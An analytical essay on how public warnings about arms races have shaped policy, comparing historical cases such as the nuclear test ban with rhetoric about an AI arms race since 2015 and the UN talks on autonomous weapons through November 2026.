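The campaign against nuclear testing is the best example of a warning that led to restraint. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll was far more powerful than its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew died that September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

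Over the next few years, scientists and campaigners told the public that fallout was reaching everyone. The chemist Linus Pauling organised a petition signed by thousands of scientists. In St Louis, a citizens' committee collected baby teeth and had them measured for strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that the body takes up like calcium. Parents could see why this mattered without understanding nuclear strategy.

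Meanwhile the nuclear powers kept testing, with one long pause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and soon afterwards set off the largest bomb ever tested. The United States also resumed testing.

In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect most such tests from outside the others' territory. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on how many inspections would be needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. France and China did not sign, and both later tested in the atmosphere.

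The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but testing moved underground, and American and Soviet designers continued to develop new warheads. The US Department of Energy lists 1,054 American tests between 1945 and 1992, of which 839 were underground.

Historians differ on how much the campaign achieved. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives the worldwide protest movement much of the credit for both the 1958 pause and the treaty. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), sets the treaty within a broader settlement over Germany, in which the Soviet Union wanted to be sure that West Germany would not get nuclear weapons. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both leaders less than a year earlier. These explanations are compatible, since public concern about fallout gave governments a reason to negotiate about testing in particular, and fear of war and of new nuclear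 powers gave them a reason to conclude the treaty.

The treaty also weakened the movement that had demanded it. Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), described how quickly Americans lost interest in nuclear weapons after 1963, although the arsenals were still growing. The campaign had focused on radioactive fallout in air and milk, which the treaty addressed. A campaign against military AI that concentrated on one harm, such as robots mistaking civilians for soldiers, might similarly lead to more accurate robots without reducing their number.

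### Who could act on the warning

All three messages about rivalry came before an arms build-up. Of the two messages warning of danger, one led to a treaty and the other led a terrorist to set up a laboratory.

| Case | Message | Remedy on offer | Could one government do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval scare | Rivalry | Eight battleships | Yes |
| Missile gap | Rivalry | More missiles | Yes |
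| German bomb | Rivalry, in private | Research on a bomb | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | Danger | Better defences at home | Yes |
| Fallout | Danger | A halt to testing | Partly |

These cases differ in the remedy proposed as well as in the message, so they do not establish that rivalry messages cause races and danger messages prevent them. Each rivalry message came with a programme that a government could begin by itself, and that an organisation such as the Admiralty or the US Air Force badly wanted. Nobody with similar influence was offering a way to make Germany or the Soviet Union stop. The fallout campaign's remedy was equally simple to state, and governments could check whether others kept to it. The later campaigns to ban blinding lasers and landmines also combined an account of suffering with a specific prohibition.

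The warnings about bioterrorism show that publicising a danger is less effective without such a remedy. The Biological Weapons Convention had already banned these weapons, and al-Qaeda was never going to observe it. More publicity could persuade governments to prepare but not al-Qaeda to hold back.

Publicity was also not always necessary. Roosevelt acted on a letter that the public never saw, and the British cabinet might have built extra ships based on secret intelligence alone. In the missile gap, at least, publicity seems to have made the programme hard to shrink once its original justification had gone. Kennedy had told voters that the country was behind, so he would have found it awkward to build less after learning that it was ahead. But the atomic project also outlived the German threat, without any public campaign, so momentum inside a government can be enough to keep a programme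 going.

### Missing cases and what is different about AI

Five cases are too few to show how often warnings have these effects, especially when people remember them because something dramatic followed. If a warning once persuaded two governments not to begin a race, little may have been written about it because no crisis or buildup followed. Warnings that everyone ignored are missing for the same reason.

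The selection of cases also favours false alarms. Wohlstetter (1974) complained that the missile gap had created a myth that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces. He argued that the United States had underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy, and had done so for much longer than the three years or so of the gap. A history of warnings about Germany in the 1930s would also look different, because Hitler was preparing for war and governments would have been wrong to discount every claim about Germany.

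AI differs from these weapons most obviously in who makes it. Only navies bought dreadnoughts, so a government that decided against one could be fairly sure it would not be built. Companies develop AI for civilian customers and will continue whether or not an army is interested. If a scare about Chinese military AI fades, the army may cancel a contract, but the technology will still be for sale. So a single decision by a defence ministry would slow military AI less than it would have slowed battleships.

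Companies also advertise what their systems can do. This reduces the attention hazard for major powers, which have had plenty of chances to notice AI, though a specific warning could still alert a small group to a use it had not considered. Gaps in published research are less conspicuous too, because companies withhold work for commercial reasons. Someone who noticed missing papers, as Flerov did, could not easily tell a military secret from a trade secret.

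AI companies are probably in a stronger position than Mulliner was. The Admiralty distrusted him, and its attaché could visit Krupp's works and see the new buildings. A government that wants to know how far ahead a foreign AI system is may have to ask a company that hopes to sell it a competing system.

The mistaken belief in a missile gap lasted four years and ended because satellites could photograph launch sites. Photographs would not settle an argument about software, so mistaken claims about a rival's AI could last longer. This is a reason to be careful with the AI race warnings made since 2015.

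## What warnings of an AI arms race have done since 2015

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The Future of Life Institute organised the letter, and thousands of people signed it, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. In the central passage, which Scharre quotes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the signatories wrote that the key question was "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting", and that a race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead.

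The letter warned of danger, but it also carried a message about rivalry. A defence planner who already expected China or Russia to push ahead could agree with all of it and conclude that his own country should start early. Scharre notes that both critics and supporters of military AI now use the phrase "AI arms race". In 2018 Michael Griffin, who ran research at the Pentagon, called for more investment by saying, "There might be an artificial intelligence arms race, but we're not yet in it." He may not have taken the phrase from the letter, because it was common in headlines by then.

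The letter had a more direct effect on the campaign for a treaty, which was already under way. Human rights groups had launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and CCW members had held their first talks in 2014. The letter added the support of people who build AI, whom governments could not easily dismiss as ignorant of the technology. In December 2016 CCW members agreed to set up a formal group of experts, which has yet to produce a treaty. The letter may have contributed to the decision to set up the group, but the informal talks were already leading to it.

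### Putin's remark and China's plan

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. On 1 September, Vladimir Putin told Russian pupils that whoever leads in AI "will become the leader in the world", in the translation in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). He also said that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge, but these remarks attracted much less attention.

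Three days later, Musk shared a report of Putin's remark and added the warning about a third world war that Zhang and Dafoe later tested on Americans. Putin's remark about rivalry thus prompted a warning about danger, but it is much harder to find a weapons programme that resulted from the remark. Russia itself did not adopt a national AI strategy until October 2019.

China's plan had more influence in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to China from the plan's publication. Soon afterwards, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* comparing the contest to the space race. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) makes the more cautious claim that "some quarters" in the United States took the plan as the start of a new period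 of technological competition.

China's July 2017 plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and noted that the leading developed countries had already made it a national strategy. The Obama administration had published an AI research strategy in October 2016. A Chinese official could therefore say that China was responding to a race, even if the plan looked to some Americans like the start of one. Much of the plan also concerned everyday life, with aims such as making society safer and more convenient.

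### The American commission and the Action Plan

The US Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its final report, in March 2021, said "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." The commissioners recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on the equipment used to make chips. They opposed a treaty ban on autonomous weapons.

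According to Transformer, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is a large increase, but much smaller than the one the commission wanted, and it left AI at about 0.2 percent of the 2024 request. (Bloomberg's estimate of $5 billion for 2020 used a much broader definition.)

There is better evidence that the commission influenced export controls. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Reporters at *WIRED* traced the restrictions to a small group of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had served on the commission. Matheny therefore brought an idea from the commission into the White House, though he might have pursued the same policy anyway. Congress, in turn, would hardly have created the commission without earlier concern.

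The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. AI companies had asked for much of this in March. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission, and that Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition.

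However, Trump had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January, before the companies made these submissions. Republicans had promised this in their 2024 platform, arguing that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Deregulation therefore had support that did not depend on China, and the race may have been only one of several reasons for it.

### How common the language of a race is

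For *Mainframes*, published in 2020, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* for language describing AI as a competition. The share of AI articles that used this language peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan and Putin's remark. Most writers used it to explain events, but a growing share used it to call for change or to criticise the idea that AI is a competition. In the United States, the calls for change came most often from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

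For *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources published in the United States. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and counted how many used each of four frames, or ways of presenting the subject.

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year its share peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
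| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

In 2015, the "killer robots" frame was almost as common in the news as the competition frame. Imbrie and colleagues note that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was very active that year. The open letter also appeared in 2015, so we cannot tell from the counts which mattered more. By 2020 the competition frame was more than seven times as common as "killer robots", so campaigners had not kept the attention they had drawn to the danger of autonomous weapons.

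These figures overstate how much of the coverage was about an arms race between states. The researchers counted an article if a word such as "battle" or "competition" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so an article about two companies competing for customers could qualify. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, supplied 380 of the 1,702 uses. More than 95 percent of AI articles used none of the four frames.

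The phrase "AI arms race" spread later than competitive language in general. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding wrote in 2018 that Google results for it had grown from fewer than 300 before 2016 to more than 50,000.

More recent studies have mixed findings. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, analysed 300,000 words from politicians, officials, companies, campaigners and others in the EU, Britain and the United States, and found that racing and war were among the four dominant metaphors. But *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news stories about AI contained lessons about caution more often than about innovation, largely because North American news is more negative in general. Readers of ordinary news may therefore hear less about a race than people who follow policy debates.

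*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2024 study of Chinese state-aligned media by Van Noort, who found much national pride and optimism but almost nothing about risk. This suggests that the Chinese public hears few warnings about AI. It does not show what Chinese military planners read. Pride in national achievement can also easily include a wish to beat the Americans.

### The argument that the race story fulfils itself

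Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, made an early version of this argument in November 2017. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), they accepted that race language partly reflected real changes in strategy, but they treated the language itself as a risk, alongside an actual race. Either could encourage people to neglect safety or make conflict more likely.

ÓhÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), calling the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the same case, arguing that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. According to the passage, the existing race is mostly between American companies trying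 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most mental work as well as people can.

Transformer gives evidence for this view of China. The government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will explore paths to general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise control of the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would probably require. The planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concludes that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and advises the United States not to provoke it into doing so.

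All this evidence concerns AGI and superintelligence, and it would be a mistake to apply it to military AI. A government can ignore superintelligence and still build huge numbers of autonomous drones. The Chinese leadership made adopting AI a goal for its armed forces in 2020, so there may be a real race in military AI even if the race to AGI and superintelligence is largely a fiction.

To show that the story fulfils itself, one would also need examples of Chinese leaders changing course because of Western talk. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, in *Palladium* magazine, describes a feedback loop in which Western talk of a winner-take-all contest drives China to speed up, and gives as an example the $47.5 billion chip fund that China announced in May 2024. However, this was China's third such fund, and the first dates from 2014. By 2024 China was also facing American export controls, which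 gave it a much more obvious reason to make its own chips. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, from the consultancy Rhodium Group, attributes the escalation to these controls and China's countermeasures rather than to rhetoric. The effects of controls and rhetoric are hard to separate, because officials who impose controls usually also talk about a race.

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, objects instead to what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He finds this belief in China as well as the United States, which is some evidence against the claim that the race story is almost entirely Western. He argues that the sacrifice does not produce a lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. If he is right, a government that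 weakens its rules to stay ahead gains very little. But Abiri does not test whether talk of a race caused the deregulation.

### How Chinese officials and experts have responded

Chinese officials have publicly called for restraint and cooperation. In a position paper on military AI in December 2021, China urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage. In July 2025, three days after the American Action Plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI at a conference in Shanghai. He must have prepared the proposal before seeing the plan, so it was not simply a reply. Such proposals suit a country with fewer advanced chips, because international limits would restrain the leader more. They may still be sincere, but nobody has tested whether China would accept limits on its own forces.

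Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the same conference. A Chinese participant in one meeting said that the Action Plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is the most direct evidence that American race language affects debate in China, but it is only one unnamed person's account, given in a meeting that included an American.

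In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's centre for international security argues that such language encourages policymakers to interpret even defensive or precautionary measures as hostile, much as in Jervis's spiral. She adds that AI makes this worse because a malfunction can look like a deliberate attack. She gives no example of a Chinese programme that sped up for this reason, so her essay supports the theory but does not test it.

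Xiao suggests small steps, such as exchanges on how to test AI for safety, joint exercises on malfunctions, and a channel for discussing incidents when it is unclear who was responsible. She thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic, and she does not ask either country to stop competing. The smaller steps would be useful even to people who think the race is real.

### Money and lighter rules

Companies have often cited competition from China when asking the US government for money or lighter regulation. In 2017, according to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition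 would leave American companies behind Chinese rivals. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the technology industry, says that companies have used the same argument against competition and privacy rules.

It is harder to show that the argument worked. Transformer describes warnings from two defence suppliers, Palantir and Scale AI, alongside the contracts they won, including up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale in 2022. Scale's chief executive told a House subcommittee in July 2023 that China was far outspending the United States, but this was more than a year after Scale's contract, so his testimony cannot have helped win it. Palantir's $10 billion is the maximum value of a deal that combined dozens of its existing Army contracts. The companies may well have benefited from fear of China, but these figures do not show by how much.

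The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with ÓhÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support for ÓhÉigeartaigh's argument. Transformer's main funder also supported some of the think tanks behind the export controls, a potential conflict of interest that the article discloses.

Warnings of an AI race have had mixed effects on regulation too. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful AI models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he objected that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of their uses. A year later he signed a milder law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban's supporters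 warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The best-documented success came in May 2026, when Trump postponed signing an executive order hours before the ceremony. The order would have created a voluntary system for the government to examine powerful AI models before their release. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (Reuters, 2026). The article also cited a claim by the news site Semafor that Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had pushed for the delay.

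The draft asked companies to share a model between 14 and 90 days before its release, according to *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Trump signed an order within two weeks, but that it gave the government at most 30 days to review a model. The race argument therefore accompanied a short delay and a shorter review period, but it might not have been the real reason for them, because the companies also stood to lose money if the government held up their products. When the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace in September, Trump again refused, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he saw AI leadership as a contest with China.

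Companies have also used the idea of a race to argue for opposite policies. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, said that the United States must restrict chip exports to stay ahead of China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position fit the company's commercial interests well, while belief in the race did not determine which policy a company wanted.

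### The case for warning

Defenders of rivalry messages can reply that a warning may be true even if a company profits from it. Scharre rejects the term "arms race" but still thinks that military competition in AI is real and that falling behind could do a country great harm. He points to the industrial revolution, when China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 percent in 1900 and Europe turned its industrial lead into military power. Chinese leaders know this history well and would have reason to compete even if no American had ever mentioned a race.

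Competition also affects particular weapons. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States should do if its rivals built "Terminators" that made decisions faster than people, "even if they're bad". If a rival is really developing such a weapon, a government that says nothing may not persuade its legislature to pay for a defence in time. In Jervis's terms, the rival is then an aggressor and a warning is useful.

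Military AI programmes are also older than most of the warnings. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency began a large AI programme called Strategic Computing, whose supporters pointed to Japan's plans for advanced computers. The Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, and in 2014 it announced the Third Offset, a strategy to keep its lead over China and Russia partly through autonomy. It set up Project Maven in April 2017, a few months before China's plan and Putin's remark. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the analyst Elsa Kania found that Chinese military thinkers had been studying the Third Offset closely and had taken notice when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016.

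The events of 2017 therefore cannot have started these programmes. But the officials who began them were already thinking about rivals, and each side was responding to the other's actions as well as its statements. This supports the claim that the competition is real, though it also means that a security dilemma may have existed before talk of a race became common.

Later warnings may still have made the programmes larger. But the biggest increase, in the Pentagon's request for 2027, came more than five years after the commission's report. Officials cited drone warfare, which gave them a reason to spend more even without talk of a race.

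### What timing and documents can establish

Timing is most useful for ruling out causes, as with Project Maven and Scale's contract. When a programme follows a warning, the warning may have caused it, but so may a war, a technical advance or a rival's actual build-up. China's plan, for instance, followed both the American strategy of 2016 and AlphaGo's victory, and its date does not show which influenced it more.

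Public documents show the reasons people gave, but people can give a reason because it is convenient. Samm Sacks quotes an "open secret" in Washington that if you "attach the word China to anything", you can get it done. The Senate's 99–1 vote shows that this is an exaggeration. Private statements are better evidence because officials have less reason to speak for effect. In January 2025 two *Axios* reporters wrote that senior Biden officials kept bringing up China in background conversations and spoke of planning every move to keep China from winning in AI. This suggests that the officials believed in the race, but they could have got that belief from intelligence or companies as easily as from public warnings.

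Historians could judge the British naval scare much better once they had the Admiralty's papers. For AI, the most useful records would be drafts of decisions such as the May 2026 order, with notes on who asked for each change, and Chinese budget papers that mention American statements. So far, there is reasonable evidence that rivalry messages helped to delay and perhaps weaken an American safety measure, but little evidence that they led any government to start a military AI programme. The danger messages brought scientists into the treaty campaign, but there is no documented case of a government slowing a weapons programme because of those messages.

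## What states have agreed on military AI

No treaty restricts military AI as such. Governments have focused mostly on regulating autonomous weapons, which they have discussed under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed that they would draft rules by 2028, but did not agree on whether the rules would be binding. They have also made voluntary promises about military AI more generally, which took less time to agree on and require less of them.

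### Twelve years in Geneva

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS). In 2018, 26 of the 88 countries taking part wanted a complete ban, according to Meduza's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов не получили поддержки в ООН* (2018). Russia, the United States, Israel and Japan did not. France and Germany proposed a political statement about the central role of people, which Russia would have accepted, but it also failed.

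The members agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine. At the 2021 review conference, a majority wanted to negotiate a treaty, but the agreed mandate was only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) blamed this outcome on a few military powers, many of them developing such weapons.

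The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision by objecting. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that this pushes agreements towards weaker terms that every member will accept. But the rule also makes major military powers more willing to take part, because the others cannot outvote them. South Korea, among others, argues that rules made without those powers would not be practical.

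In 2023 the members asked the expert group to draft "elements of an instrument", without saying whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report in September 2026. He called the report "a monumental result", according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria's delegate said the report fell well below his country's expectations because a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

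American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*. They removed a requirement that a person check targets preselected by AI before a strike. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the final version no longer refers to ethics, predictability and reliability, or the design and development of weapons.

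### Prohibited weapons and regulated weapons

Most supporters of a treaty want it to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. For example, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, would prohibit the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects a commander cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. An army could use other autonomous weapons if it limited the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. People would have to be able to switch the weapon off in time, and it could not significantly change its own mission without them.

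The draft covers any system that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. In den Bosch told the group's last session that this depends on what a system can do, not what its makers designed it for. A warship's missile defences would therefore probably count even with the automatic mode switched off. They would almost certainly be legal, but the definition explains why states with many automated defences care about the wording of the rules.

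The prohibitions would add little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons. A state could accept the prohibitions without giving up anything it considers lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants states to go further and prohibit all autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people.

In a working paper for the expert group, the ICRC (2026) also asked for a rule that autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house that soldiers use for an afternoon is a lawful target while they are using it, but an autonomous weapon launched that afternoon could strike after they have left and a family has moved back in. The rule would bar armies from using autonomous weapons against the house at all, though a human pilot could still attack it while the soldiers were there.

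The December draft would have placed some limits on both use and development. It would have barred states from manufacturing, acquiring or stockpiling weapons that they could never use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. It would also have required states to take the rules into account in design and development. If the eventual instrument follows the September 2026 version, it will mostly govern use, and laboratories could continue development as before.

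In 2018, China said that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. It later defined unacceptable autonomous weapons as only those that, among other things, cannot be stopped once started, and few armies would want such weapons.

Limits on use can work even when both sides own the weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas but not its production. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany built up large stocks but never used them against each other's forces, each knowing that the other could retaliate. However, with these stocks either could have broken the rule within days. The protocol also did nothing to slow research, and Germany discovered nerve gas while the ban was in force.

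### The vote in October and the conference in November

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where all UN members discuss disarmament, passed a non-binding resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained.

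The vote was almost the same as in November 2023, when the committee passed its first resolution on these weapons by 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions. That resolution, described in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, mostly asked the Secretary-General to collect opinions, so supporters have kept their majority while asking for considerably more. They have lost the support of the United States, which did not oppose the 2023 resolution. India voted against that resolution but not against the one in 2026.

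Both the 2023 resolution and an ICRC advocacy paper from before the conference cite an arms race as a reason to act. Most governments seem to accept these danger messages, which are addressed directly to them. The votes are not evidence that the messages changed any minds. The five states that voted no in 2026 include some of the most active developers.

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union and campaign groups take part in the debate, so the members could not adopt an agenda that day. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document.

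Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026) reports that, on the last scheduled day, a diplomat told AFP that only one delegation still actively opposed opening negotiations. The diplomat did not name the delegation, but participants described Russia as the main obstacle. The talks ended early on Saturday with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument, because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be binding.

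Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding instrument was "still open", the Turkish broadcaster Anews reported. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair, because the members have moved from listing the elements of an instrument to drafting one, but in 2028 they will again need consensus, which Russia or the United States could again refuse.

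No government is known to have changed, delayed or cancelled a weapons programme because of the CCW talks, though such an effect could be hard to see from outside. For example, a defence ministry might quietly avoid a design that it expected a treaty to prohibit.

### Why opponents refuse binding rules

Konstantin Vorontsov of Russia's foreign ministry told the November conference that international law fully applies to autonomous weapons and needs no adaptation, according to Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ*. In September a Russian delegate had said he saw no convincing reason for preventive restrictions, that the weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide for itself how people control them.

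Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Kommersant that Russia objects to setting prohibitions before states agree on what is being prohibited, but not to rules as such. He said Russia fears that a ban on "killer robots" would cover highly automated systems already in service. He warned against another treaty like the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which he thinks was adopted hastily and changed little in practice.

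The United States also starts from existing law, but emphasises testing and legal reviews of weapons. In September its delegate said that the experts needed more time to work out how the law applies and when a modified system needs a new review. She suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice in the meantime. According to Kozyulin, Israel holds that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful, since much depends on where an army uses it and what part people play.

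India warned against stigmatising new technology or hindering legitimate research, and said states face different security situations. Turkey, which makes and exports armed drones, objects to any binding instrument. In a statement recorded by the United Nations, its delegate said human control should not mean constant, direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use. She also ruled out any duty to share source code or training data.

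Autonomous weapons are already subject to law, but even if all states agreed that "existing law applies", some would have stricter duties than others, as Turkey's statement illustrates. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to review whether new weapons are lawful, and Turkey, the United States, Israel and India have not joined it. The United States reviews its weapons anyway, but as a matter of its own policy.

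Kozyulin's example is the Arms Trade Treaty. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus, supporters took the treaty to a majority vote in the General Assembly. Russia, one of the largest arms exporters, never joined. A treaty made over the objections of powerful states may well change little, but this is partly because those states choose not to join.

The opposition is also broader than the October vote suggests. RBC-Ukraine, citing a report in *The Guardian*, says that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding document in November. France had said in September that the next mandate could be one for negotiations, so its preference may have reflected what it thought was achievable. Still, the consensus rule allows a hesitant government to support a treaty in public and keep its own objections private as long as Russia blocks it.

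### The ban on blinding lasers

The CCW has banned a weapon before armies deployed it widely. In October 1995 its members adopted a protocol against lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It prohibits using or transferring such weapons, but not developing or owning them. It also allows lasers that blind people as a side effect of another use.

Some programmes still stopped. The US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser, the Laser Countermeasure System, that same month, shortly after the Pentagon adopted a policy against weapons designed to blind. A Chinese company that had offered a blinding laser, the ZM-87, for sale earlier that year reportedly stopped making it around 2000. A limit on use can apparently end development too, because an army has little reason to finish a weapon it never expects to use.

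Campaigning by the Red Cross and human rights groups, along with the prospect of a ban, probably contributed more to the American cancellation than the treaty did. The treaty did not take effect until 1998, so it cannot have forced the decision. The weapon's limited value also helped, since soldiers had other ways to disable an enemy. Armies could also keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs.

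Autonomy is useful in far more situations than blinding lasers are, so a general ban would require armies to give up much more. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be closer to the laser protocol, because it would prohibit one use that many people find repellent. But armies fighting with drones already have a reason to want such weapons, since a drone that can finish its attack alone still works after the enemy jams its radio link.

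According to RBC-Ukraine, the CCW has not produced a new law regulating a weapon in the past 30 years. It did add a protocol in 2003, but that deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war. The conditions that allowed the laser ban may be rare.

### The landmine treaty

In 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree on a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate one outside the CCW. Fourteen months later, in December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty that prohibits the use, development, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join.

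Under the landmine treaty, member countries destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and legal trade in these weapons almost ceased. The United States did not join, but it also stopped producing anti-personnel mines for many years. Its export moratorium dates from 1992, before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it. The campaign against landmines probably influenced both US decisions.

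The treaty did not stop Russia from using mines extensively in Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to withdraw from it because of the threat from Russia. Each had concluded that giving up a weapon its most likely enemy would use had become too dangerous.

The states that want rules on autonomous weapons could follow the same route. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW failed, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as a forum. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, and the landmine case supports that timeline.

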